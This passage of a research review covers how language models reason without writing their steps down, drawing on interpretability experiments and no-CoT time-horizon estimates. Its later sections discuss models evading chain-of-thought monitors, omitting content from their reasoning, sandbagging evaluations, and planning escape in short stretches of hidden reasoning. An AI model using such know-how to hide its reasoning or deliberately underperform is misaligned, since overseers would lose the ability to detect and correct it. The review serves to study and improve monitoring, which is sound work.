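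Researchers can also train a probe to estimate one quantity from the vectors. Probes can find information that the logit lens misses, but researchers must already know what to look for.

Both tools show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, Yuchi and colleagues' probes could recover the right answer to comparisons that the models then got wrong. The name "Tesla" might also cause the model to represent his age at death, whatever the question is about.

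To find out whether a state matters, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. This is called activation patching when the replacement comes from another run of the model. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) measures the effect as

effect = P(right answer in the normal run) − P(right answer in the patched run).

If patching one vector lowers the probability of "radon" from 0.7 to 0.2, the effect is 0.5. This drop suggests that the original vector helped produce the answer, but the patch may just have damaged the network. To rule this out, researchers can copy in the vector from a question about someone who died at 79. If the model then answers "gold", the element the swap predicts, random damage is a very unlikely explanation. This is the same as the francium test, except that the researchers supply the wrong age themselves.

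### Looking for the first and second hops

In early 2024, before they built SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues looked for both hops inside three Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they checked whether changing the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" made "Stevie" more likely according to the logit lens. For the second, they shifted the hidden state to make "Stevie" more likely. If the model was using Stevie Wonder to find the mother, its predictions should then have moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

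The table shows how often each test gave the expected result at the best layer. Chance is 50%.

| Parameters | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% |

Evidence for the first hop became clearer in larger models, but evidence for the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a limit of current architectures or training. These results are averages, and they varied widely between types of question. When the question asked for the president of a country identified by its anthem, both hops passed their tests more than 80% of the time at every model size.

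These tests count only the direction of a change, so a tiny rise in the probability of "Stevie" counts as much as a large one. In the smallest model, the first-hop result also peaked in the last layer, where the score is the probability of writing "Stevie" next and it is too late for the result to help with the second hop. Both tests succeeded together on at most 46% of prompts in this model, compared with 25% by chance. But if the two successes were unrelated, we would expect about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45%. The study therefore provides some evidence for each hop, but little evidence that they tend to occur on the same prompts.

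Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied when each hop happens. They applied Patchscopes to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer (John Lennon) first became readable around layer 8 on average, and the final answer (Yoko Ono) around layer 17. These averages cover questions that the model got right and for which Patchscopes found the name. Patchscopes found the intermediate answer in only about half of the questions the model got right.

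On questions the models got wrong despite knowing both facts, the intermediate answer appeared later in four of the six models. Biran and colleagues suspected that it sometimes arrives after the layers that store the second fact. To test this, they took a vector from a higher layer and put it back into a lower one, so that the layers in between would process it again. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions the models had failed.

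That range is generous, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some successes may have been lucky. Someone who didn't know the answer also couldn't tell which pair to use. But the explanation has held up well, since Zhang and colleagues' looped networks later succeeded on second hops that a standard network could not do.

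Yang and colleagues' suggestion of a limit has held up less well. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the compositionality gap shrank as Llama 3 models grew from one billion to 70 billion parameters, and newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro answer many two-hop questions correctly. The second hop has evidently improved since Llama 2, but we can't tell from behaviour alone whether size, training data or architecture caused the improvement.

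### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence that a model uses the intermediate answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affected one another. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

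The researchers then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "capital" features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features mostly intact, but the answer was no longer a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

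The prompt still said "Dallas", so a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name Sacramento. The swap shows that Claude can take the second hop from an intermediate answer. It is weaker evidence of how much Claude normally relies on that answer, because researchers can inject a concept more strongly than it would naturally occur, and some swaps to places other than US states did need a stronger injection. The tracing also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. Composition and a shortcut can therefore contribute to the same answer, which makes it harder to classify correct answers as one or the other.

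The more recent *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extended the swap to a longer chain. It showed the Canadian flag to a model that can process images and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital. Altering the model's internal representation of the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica", so the change carried through both later steps. Across 40 similar questions, changing the country alone could redirect the answer, and changing the capital as well gave better control.

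### Comparison and composition use different circuits

Comparing two facts and chaining them seem to require different arrangements inside the network. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer networks from scratch on invented facts, as Zhang and colleagues later did. Wang and Yue's team then patched states to find which ones affected the answer.

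On composition questions, the upper layers used a second copy of the facts to complete the next hop. On comparison questions, the lower layers retrieved both values at the same time and the upper layers compared them, so the networks needed only one copy of each fact. This explains why the networks could compare values they had seen only as separate facts, while their accuracy on two-hop questions made from such facts stayed at zero even after two million training steps.

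The networks learned to compose only after grokking, an improvement that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. When accuracy on the training questions passed 99%, the composition network had scored at most 9.2% on new combinations of practised facts. It became almost perfect after about 50 times as much training. Wang and colleagues think this happens because training gradually favours solutions that store less. Their training data had 7.2 two-hop answers for every basic fact, so memorising everything means storing 8.2 items per fact, while composing means storing at most two, one for each copy of the fact.

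Wang and colleagues inferred that the network mostly memorises two-hop answers before grokking, but *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that an ungrokked network already followed the same reasoning path as a grokked one on familiar kinds of data. The networks in the 2026 study share parameters across layers, so each finding may be right for its own architecture. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that most evidence about grokking comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

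Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that networks inherently struggle to compare facts internally, but Wang and colleagues' network learned to do it, given enough training on comparisons. The parallel retrieval fits Greenblatt's finding that large models are much better at adding two recalled numbers than at using the total to look up an element.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how behaviour can mislead. They withheld the values of some items and gave the network only comparisons between those items and others. To compare two of the withheld items, a person would have to search for other items that connect them. The network got 99.3% of these questions right without doing most of that inference when asked, because it had already inferred most of the missing values during training. It then answered using the same comparison circuit as before.

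### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Researchers usually don't know exactly which intermediate steps a language model should take. Models trained to reason in hidden vectors are useful for testing because researchers can give them tasks with known steps. Such a model produces a few vectors before its answer instead of written reasoning. Each vector goes back into the first layer, so the model can take more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows.

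Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a method that trains one network both to write out its steps and to replace them with hidden vectors. Training pushes the two modes towards the same internal state just before the answer. The task was to multiply a running value by the next number, add one, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. Given 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

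On these two-hop problems, the intermediate value could be read from all six hidden vectors with the logit lens, and probes predicted it with near certainty. Liang and Pan also ran patching experiments in which they corrupted the second number in the problem. Restoring the state at the marker just before the hidden vectors could bring accuracy back to 100%, and restoring the first hidden vector recovered about 80%. But restoring one of the later vectors had no effect on accuracy, even though the value was still readable there. Information about the final number went directly from the problem to the answer position.

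CODI formed both intermediate values on three-hop problems. With four or more hops, even at 31, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable. Allowing up to 20 hidden vectors did not reliably produce a fuller chain of them.

Liang and Pan argue that long chains of this kind don't require the network to retain all the information. If the running value is multiplied by 10, for example, then 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, so the difference between them no longer matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values in this way, but none do when the divisor is a prime number such as 41. With a prime divisor, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. A second task that used arbitrary rules instead of arithmetic showed the same pattern, which supports their explanation.

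However, 20 of those 29 multipliers only merge values in pairs, so the network often still needs information from much earlier in the chain. It may keep that information in a form that the logit lens and probes can't detect. But patching the hidden vectors partly repaired errors in earlier numbers, with more success for recent ones, so the early steps had left some trace.

The hidden vectors may also be unnecessary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested CODI and a similar method, Coconut, on logic puzzles requiring three to six steps. On one set, a small Coconut model scored 98%, compared with 76% for a model trained to answer immediately. But when they shortened or removed the hidden reasoning, the answers rarely changed. When they trained a single model to answer both with and without the vectors, Coconut's advantage disappeared. The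 gain had apparently come from training on worked solutions, rather than from the hidden vectors, which earlier researchers thought let a model search many paths at once.

The models did need the vectors to solve arithmetic word problems. When the answer was correct, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could find the expected steps in up to 65 to 93% of cases, depending on the model. They found them less often when the answer was wrong. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The most likely tokens for successive vectors included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

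### A weak signature: the Hidden CoT Detection Score

Since internal measurements take so much work, a reliable score based mostly on behaviour would be valuable. In August 2026, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, proposed one called the Hidden CoT Detection Score. They gave a model each question in three ways: with a request for step-by-step reasoning, with a request for only the answer, and with no instruction about reasoning. They then measured which of the first two the neutral version resembled:

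score = distance(neutral, answer only) − distance(neutral, step by step).

The distance combines six measures. Two are based on the model's uncertainty about each next token, and a third is the time it takes per token. The other three measure whether rewording changes its answer, whether an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog affects its accuracy, and whether suppressing internal states from apparently important steps affects its accuracy. A positive score means the model behaves more like it does when told to reason.

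Singh and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, one tuned to reason (Thinking) and one to follow instructions (Instruct). They used 50 school mathematics problems and, as a check, 50 single-step sums and 50 simple factual questions. The table gives results from one of their two computing set-ups, before and after they adjusted the measures for reply length.

| Task | Thinking, before | Thinking, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
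|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2.37 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Single-step arithmetic | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Factual lookup | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Before the adjustment, the score was significantly positive in five of the eight checks across both set-ups, even though questions such as "What is 8 × 6?" don't need several steps. The score largely reflected reply length. After the adjustment, only one check was significant, and only barely. With eight independent tests, at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance about a third of the time. But all eight scores were still above zero, averaging about 0.28, so the adjustment may not have completely removed the effect of length. It may also have removed some real signal, since reasoning can make replies longer.

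Even with a perfect adjustment, the score would do little to distinguish latent reasoning from ordinary written reasoning, which a no-CoT test excludes from the start. The neutral prompt lets the model write as much as it likes, and on a separate set of yes-or-no questions the typical reply was 254 tokens for Instruct and 1,012 for Thinking. A model that wrote out its reasoning without being asked would get a positive score. The one internal measure didn't help much either. It was usually zero or undefined, and in one set-up its 70 non-zero values split almost evenly between positive and negative. Singh and colleagues say that a positive score does not prove latent reasoning.

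### When only the behaviour is available

Behavioural and internal evidence agree best on which kinds of question are hard. Questions that require chaining facts are harder than those that require recalling them in parallel, and the circuits suggest why. The two kinds of evidence agree less on how a model reached a particular answer, because a correct "Austin" can come from two routes at once and a correct comparison can draw on an inference made during training.

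A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two internal paths, one that estimates the total and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. If the estimating path fails and the last-digit path works, wrong totals should often end in the right digit, which testers could check from the model's answers alone. Greenblatt's near misses on sums of recalled facts would be good cases to check, provided that the model had recalled the numbers correctly.

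Outsiders can't probe or patch closed models, so this kind of indirect check is often all they can do. The evidence about multi-hop answers from GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro is therefore almost entirely behavioural. Developers can examine their own models, as Anthropic did again in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), but others can't repeat the work on the same network. In an outside commentary on that research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

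Access to a model's internals would not by itself settle every case. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

A practical compromise would be to calibrate behavioural tests on open models first. Testers could collect cases in which an open model gives Tesla's age at death as 87 and answers "francium", then check whether 87 is readable in the middle layers and whether replacing it with 86 changes the answer to "radon". If the wrong answer consistently occurred with this internal state across several open models, the same error in a closed model would be stronger evidence of the same intermediate step. The closed model might still work differently,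 especially if it loops and the open ones do not.

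## What does unwritten reasoning mean for monitoring?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) argues for having one AI system monitor another's written reasoning, because a model that thinks in human language may reveal an intention to misbehave before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that this can be far more effective than watching only what a model does, but both papers warn that the method is fragile.

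A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't see unwritten steps, but if a harmful plan takes more reasoning than the model can do internally, the model has to write some of it down. So the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing roughly limits what the monitor can miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this limit. OpenAI gave Astra programming work together with a secret mathematics problem, chosen to be too hard for Astra to solve without writing. Astra could solve these problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions noticed every time.

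A limit on how much a model can reason without writing constrains hidden planning less than it seems to. *astra is hard to monitor*, a long outside critique of the system card, points out that written notes can help with the harmless-looking parts of a plan, just as someone plotting a revolution can write down train times in a notebook that the secret police will read. Only the incriminating reasoning has to stay unwritten, and it may be short.

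### Measuring what a model can do without writing

The no-CoT time horizon is an attempt to measure this amount. It is the time a person needs for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), the main study, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, questions about scheming and other subjects. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, who co-wrote the study, summarise it in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

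They needed to know how long each question takes a person. For some benchmarks they had measured times, for others they ran small trials, and for the rest they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for estimates. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ),

where *t* is the human time and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the horizon.

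GPT-5.5's no-CoT horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models, this horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). As a check, the researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days. Horizons for software tasks with written reasoning have doubled about twice as fast as the no-CoT horizon, because most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from models writing out more reasoning.

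A three-minute horizon refers to tasks that take a person about three minutes, however long the model takes. The model can't necessarily do everything a person can do in that time. People are slow at arithmetic, so a calculation can count as minutes of human work while revealing little about the model's judgement. Ward and colleagues think a three-minute horizon might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long-term bid for power. They extrapolated the trend to about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030.

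### Why Astra's horizon depends on assumptions

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed the no-CoT time horizon projected for 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested it on 37 of the benchmarks and put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. At the earlier pace, increasing the horizon from three minutes to that range would have taken 2.4 to 3.8 years.

But the test was too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need long tasks that it fails, and they had few. Many of Astra's failures were on puzzles that take people only a few minutes, such as sudoku. The fitted curve was therefore almost flat, with *s* at only 0.276 on the 31 short-answer benchmarks. At that slope, making a task ten times longer divides the odds of success by only 10^0.276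 ≈ 1.9.

A flat curve makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes. Suppose a slightly different choice of questions raised Astra's success rate from 50% to 62% at some length, which adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds. The estimated horizon would then grow by a factor of

*e*^(0.5/0.276) ≈ 6.

The best fit on the real tasks alone was 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 minutes to far longer than any task in the set.

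To get a usable number, the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the best fit to 19 minutes. They also tried other numbers of imaginary benchmarks and other task lengths.

| Shortest imaginary task | 1 benchmark | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 37 minutes | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |
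| 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 39 minutes | 21 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 28 minutes |

These are median estimates. Without the imaginary benchmarks, the median is 7.2 hours. A reader objected that the zeros weren't based on evidence and contradicted the curve fitted to the real data. The testers replied that we can learn little from a curve fitted to saturated tasks, and that it would be surprising if Astra could do 32 hours of work without writing. That is a fair defence of the zeros, but it doesn't justify using ten imaginary benchmarks instead of three. The testers chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks that Astra had mastered. Even with the zeros, the curve fits poorly. It gives Astra about a 26% chance on a two-hour task, although the testers had entered zero for tasks of that length.

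Competition mathematics is a better guide because Astra has not mastered it. Astra got 77% of the problems right, which gives a median horizon of 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41. AISI separately measured horizons on competition mathematics of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Outside mathematics, Astra's horizon varies so widely that a single figure for "unwritten reasoning" hides most of the variation. Among the benchmarks that gave a stable estimate, it ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on a task that involved monitoring another model's actions.

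We can be more confident that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 than we can be about its horizon. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, by an average of 19.5 percentage points. Some of this difference may come from the prompt, because the testers gave Astra a new instruction that helped it answer immediately and did not rerun GPT-5.5 with that instruction. They don't think this affects the comparison much.

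### Opaque serial depth

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra improved so much. One suspect is looping, which can increase a network's opaque serial depth.

Redwood Research has worked out how to measure this depth, building on a definition by Google DeepMind researchers. It treats the network as a circuit of very simple operations, each of which combines two numbers into one, and counts the operations along the longest unreadable path. For a standard network with *L* layers, vectors of length *w* and a text of *n* tokens, the depth is roughly

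*L* × (4⌈log₂ *w*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. A network with 60 layers, vectors of length 7,168 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Writing a chain of thought leaves this figure almost unchanged, however long the chain is, because every token is a point at which a person can read what the model passes on. Running all the layers twice doubles it to 10,320. If the model instead reasoned in 1,000 hidden vectors, each feeding the next, the depth would be about five million.

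No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has hardly grown in recent years. Developers can calculate depth before training a model, so it could serve as an early warning. But depth measures only how much sequential work a model has the capacity to do, and the earlier experiments on hops showed that networks often use that capacity poorly.

Looping is attractive because it can save computing power; some studies found that looped networks match standard ones with 50 to 90% less, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt's first reaction, that the news about Astra, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Jakub Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of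 GPT-4's, some of the alarmed researchers called the design less bad than they had feared. Several experts in Kahn's article were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors, who might copy the method and take it much further.

### Better pretraining or more depth?

OpenAI attributes most of the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence. A model's perplexity measures how well it predicts text:

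perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(actual next token)).

A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's November research links lower perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to better reasoning without a chain of thought. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and concludes that better pretraining reliably makes models harder to monitor. The correlation does not explain how networks reason without a chain of thought, but one plausible explanation is that better-trained networks store more facts where later layers can use them.

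The critics doubt that intelligence alone explains Astra's unwritten reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* estimates that, on the existing trend, a model as capable as Astra should have a mathematics horizon of five to nine minutes, but AISI measured about 31 minutes. Its author calls the gap "dark matter" and lists looping, changes in the training data and accidental pressure on the written reasoning as possible causes. Redwood Research says only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

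The two sides are sometimes talking about different things. The system card expresses confidence that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, meaning how well a model follows instructions about what its written reasoning should look like. Solving problems without writing out the reasoning is a separate ability, and OpenAI itself reports that some architectural changes improve it. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, made the broader claim that the overall drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture.

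Error patterns offer a little evidence here. Extra depth should help most on tasks whose steps depend on each other, and many of Astra's gains appear to be on such tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual rules) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following links through a supplied table | 63% | 100% |
| Written A-level questions | 69% | 78% |
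| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Sudoku doesn't fit the pattern, since solving one usually takes a long series of dependent deductions. Perhaps the series is too long for Astra even with looping, or perhaps depth was not what improved. Better pretraining could also help with sequential tasks, so the pattern is only weak evidence for the depth explanation. A cleaner test, which only a developer could run, would compare a looped model with an unlooped one of the same perplexity. Outsiders could check whether Astra's horizon is longer than its perplexity would predict, based on other models. draganover wants every leading company to publish the figures needed for this check, as OpenAI has.

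The cause of unwritten reasoning affects what developers can do about it. If the cause is looping, they can loop the network less or not at all. But if better text prediction is enough to let models reason without writing it down, every improvement in pretraining will make them harder to monitor. For this reason, *astra is hard to monitor* expresses hope that OpenAI's explanation is wrong.

### The evidence from AISI and OpenAI

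In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to predict in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight would erode without intervention. By December, AISI had tests to compare with this prediction. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

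*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions, but the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI measured control over written reasoning only when it had told models what to leave out, so the results don't show how often models omit content in this way in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful and sees no sign that the trend will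 reverse by itself.

OpenAI's tests found much the same. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, Astra could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning in 61% of medium-length samples, compared with 16% for Sol. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra even when Astra was not told to hide anything, mostly because Astra wrote less. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. This would be expected if a model no longer needed to write down some of its steps, even if it had no intention of concealing them.

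Some evidence suggests that training can instead make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But a model that writes more informative reasoning may be just as able to work without it, so this training would help with monitoring what a model usually does more than what it could do.

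### What error patterns can offer an overseer

Behavioural signatures describe what a model does across many questions. If a tester finds that a model joins two known facts 60% of the time, that is evidence about its abilities, but it reveals very little about what the model computed when it handled a particular request. Inherited errors such as "francium" are an exception, because one answer can reveal the intermediate step. The tester can infer that step because they set the question and know the periodic table. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent considered breaking a rule has no comparable reference for interpreting the agent's output.

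Signatures are more useful for deciding how far to trust a monitor. If tests show that a model fails a certain kind of task unless it writes out its steps, an overseer can be fairly confident that the steps will appear in the text whenever the model succeeds at such a task. But the overseer needs to know the most the model can do without writing out its steps, and tests show only what it did, which is why Ward and colleagues call their horizons a lower bound. A better prompt might raise the score, as the new instruction for Astra may have done. A 50% success rate is also a lenient cutoff for failure if a single success could do harm.

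Strong models also leave few errors to study. Astra, for example, answered all 1,000 questions in the lookup task correctly. If its true error rate were *e*, the chance of a perfect score would be (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 0.3%. The tester learns that errors are rare but, without mistakes to compare, can't tell whether the model followed the links in sequence or joined them in parallel. Collecting 50 errors takes about 5,000 questions at 99% accuracy, but only 200 at 75%.

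The obvious remedy is harder questions. A model whose estimates of people's ages at death are typically wrong by half a year will be right 92% of the time when the ages differ by one year, and almost always when they differ by five. With a gap of three months, the formula for two noisy values gives

Φ(0.25 / (0.5√2)) ≈ 64%,

so the distance effect would reappear among people whose lifespans differed by a few months. Testers can also use the model's confidence, as Shaki and colleagues did with GPT-3, if the provider releases the probabilities. Repeated sampling is a weaker substitute, and the testers who estimated Astra's horizon could not adjust its randomness and saw almost no variation in its answers.

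Everything so far assumes that the model is trying. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could distort any of these patterns. OpenAI tested models that it had told to underperform and concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

Some distortions would be visible in the errors. Suppose a model would normally be right with probability *p*(*d*) when two ages differ by *d* years, but deliberately reverses a random share *u* of its answers. Its measured accuracy is

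(1 − *u*) × *p*(*d*) + *u* × (1 − *p*(*d*)).

If the model's estimates have a typical error of five years and it reverses a fifth of its answers, it will score 66% at a gap of five years and 80% at 20 years. A model that had less precise estimates but reversed no answers, and also scored 66% at five years, should reach about 95% at 20. The extra errors on easy questions would be a reason to investigate, although a model that sometimes misreads the question would produce the same plateau. Reversals would be harder to detect if the model chose them less randomly.

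*astra is hard to monitor* suggests looking for inconsistencies across many tests, because a model can lower a single score more easily than it can keep its answers consistent across many. Related questions can reveal such inconsistencies, as when a model names the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death but claims not to know whether he outlived Mozart. Chen and colleagues found that honest models are inconsistent too, so the tester would first need to know how often this happens in models with no reason to underperform.

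### Does trivia say anything about planning?

One could object that a model's score on Greenblatt's chains has little bearing on the unwritten reasoning that overseers worry about. The facts in those chains have almost nothing to do with each other, while the facts in a plan are usually related. For example, an agent that notices a log file may need to connect it with the people who read logs, and then with what they would do if they saw something odd. People often write about these connections.

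Greenblatt chose unrelated subjects to keep models from answering from memory. More familiar material may well be easier, as it was for Claude Opus 4, although Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse on better-known facts, perhaps by chance. If chains of related facts are generally easier, a model that succeeds with unrelated ones can probably also combine facts when planning. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might manage four steps through familiar material even if it can't get from an actor's birthday to a US state.

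The objection is stronger against counting hops than against time horizons. *Think Fast*, which Greenblatt co-authored, included tasks closer to the concern, such as questions about strategic scheming. Astra scored 92% on the numerical version of these questions and 85% on the open-ended version, while GPT-5.5 scored 68% and 36%. Astra was also much better at following links, but with only two models, this could just reflect general improvement. The open-ended version also lets a model write a longer answer, which gives it some visible text to work with.

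Recalling facts may be the wrong bottleneck to test, because an agent's instructions, files and earlier actions are already in its context, and it can often plan without retrieving much from memory. Astra's ten-link lookups may therefore be a better guide to an agent's unwritten reasoning than the four or five hops that Subramani estimated Astra could manage from memory. Planning also involves comparing several courses of action and predicting how others will respond, which neither test requires.

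Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how much harm an agent could do in the estimated time. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking first steps, and that an agent could repeat this many times during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to make real long-term plans or evade good monitors if companies were competent, but found the trend extremely worrying.

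For a model that reasons in text, the opaque serial depth of a whole task is, by Redwood Research's definition, the same as that of a single pass, however many passes the task takes. The model can do many short stretches of unwritten reasoning, but to combine them into a long argument it has to pass results through its text or actions, where a monitor at least has a chance of noticing them. A model with a hidden memory that carried over from one pass to the next would not have this limit.

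Testers could check this objection directly by using the same kind of chain with different material. They could describe an invented office, including who approves which request and what each approval allows, and have the model immediately answer questions that take two, three or four steps. Replacing the people and requests with random codes would give a second set with the same structure but no familiar associations. If accuracy fell equally fast in both sets as the number of steps grew, trivia would be a reasonable stand-in for planning. If it fell much more slowly in the office set, trivia scores would understate what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning.
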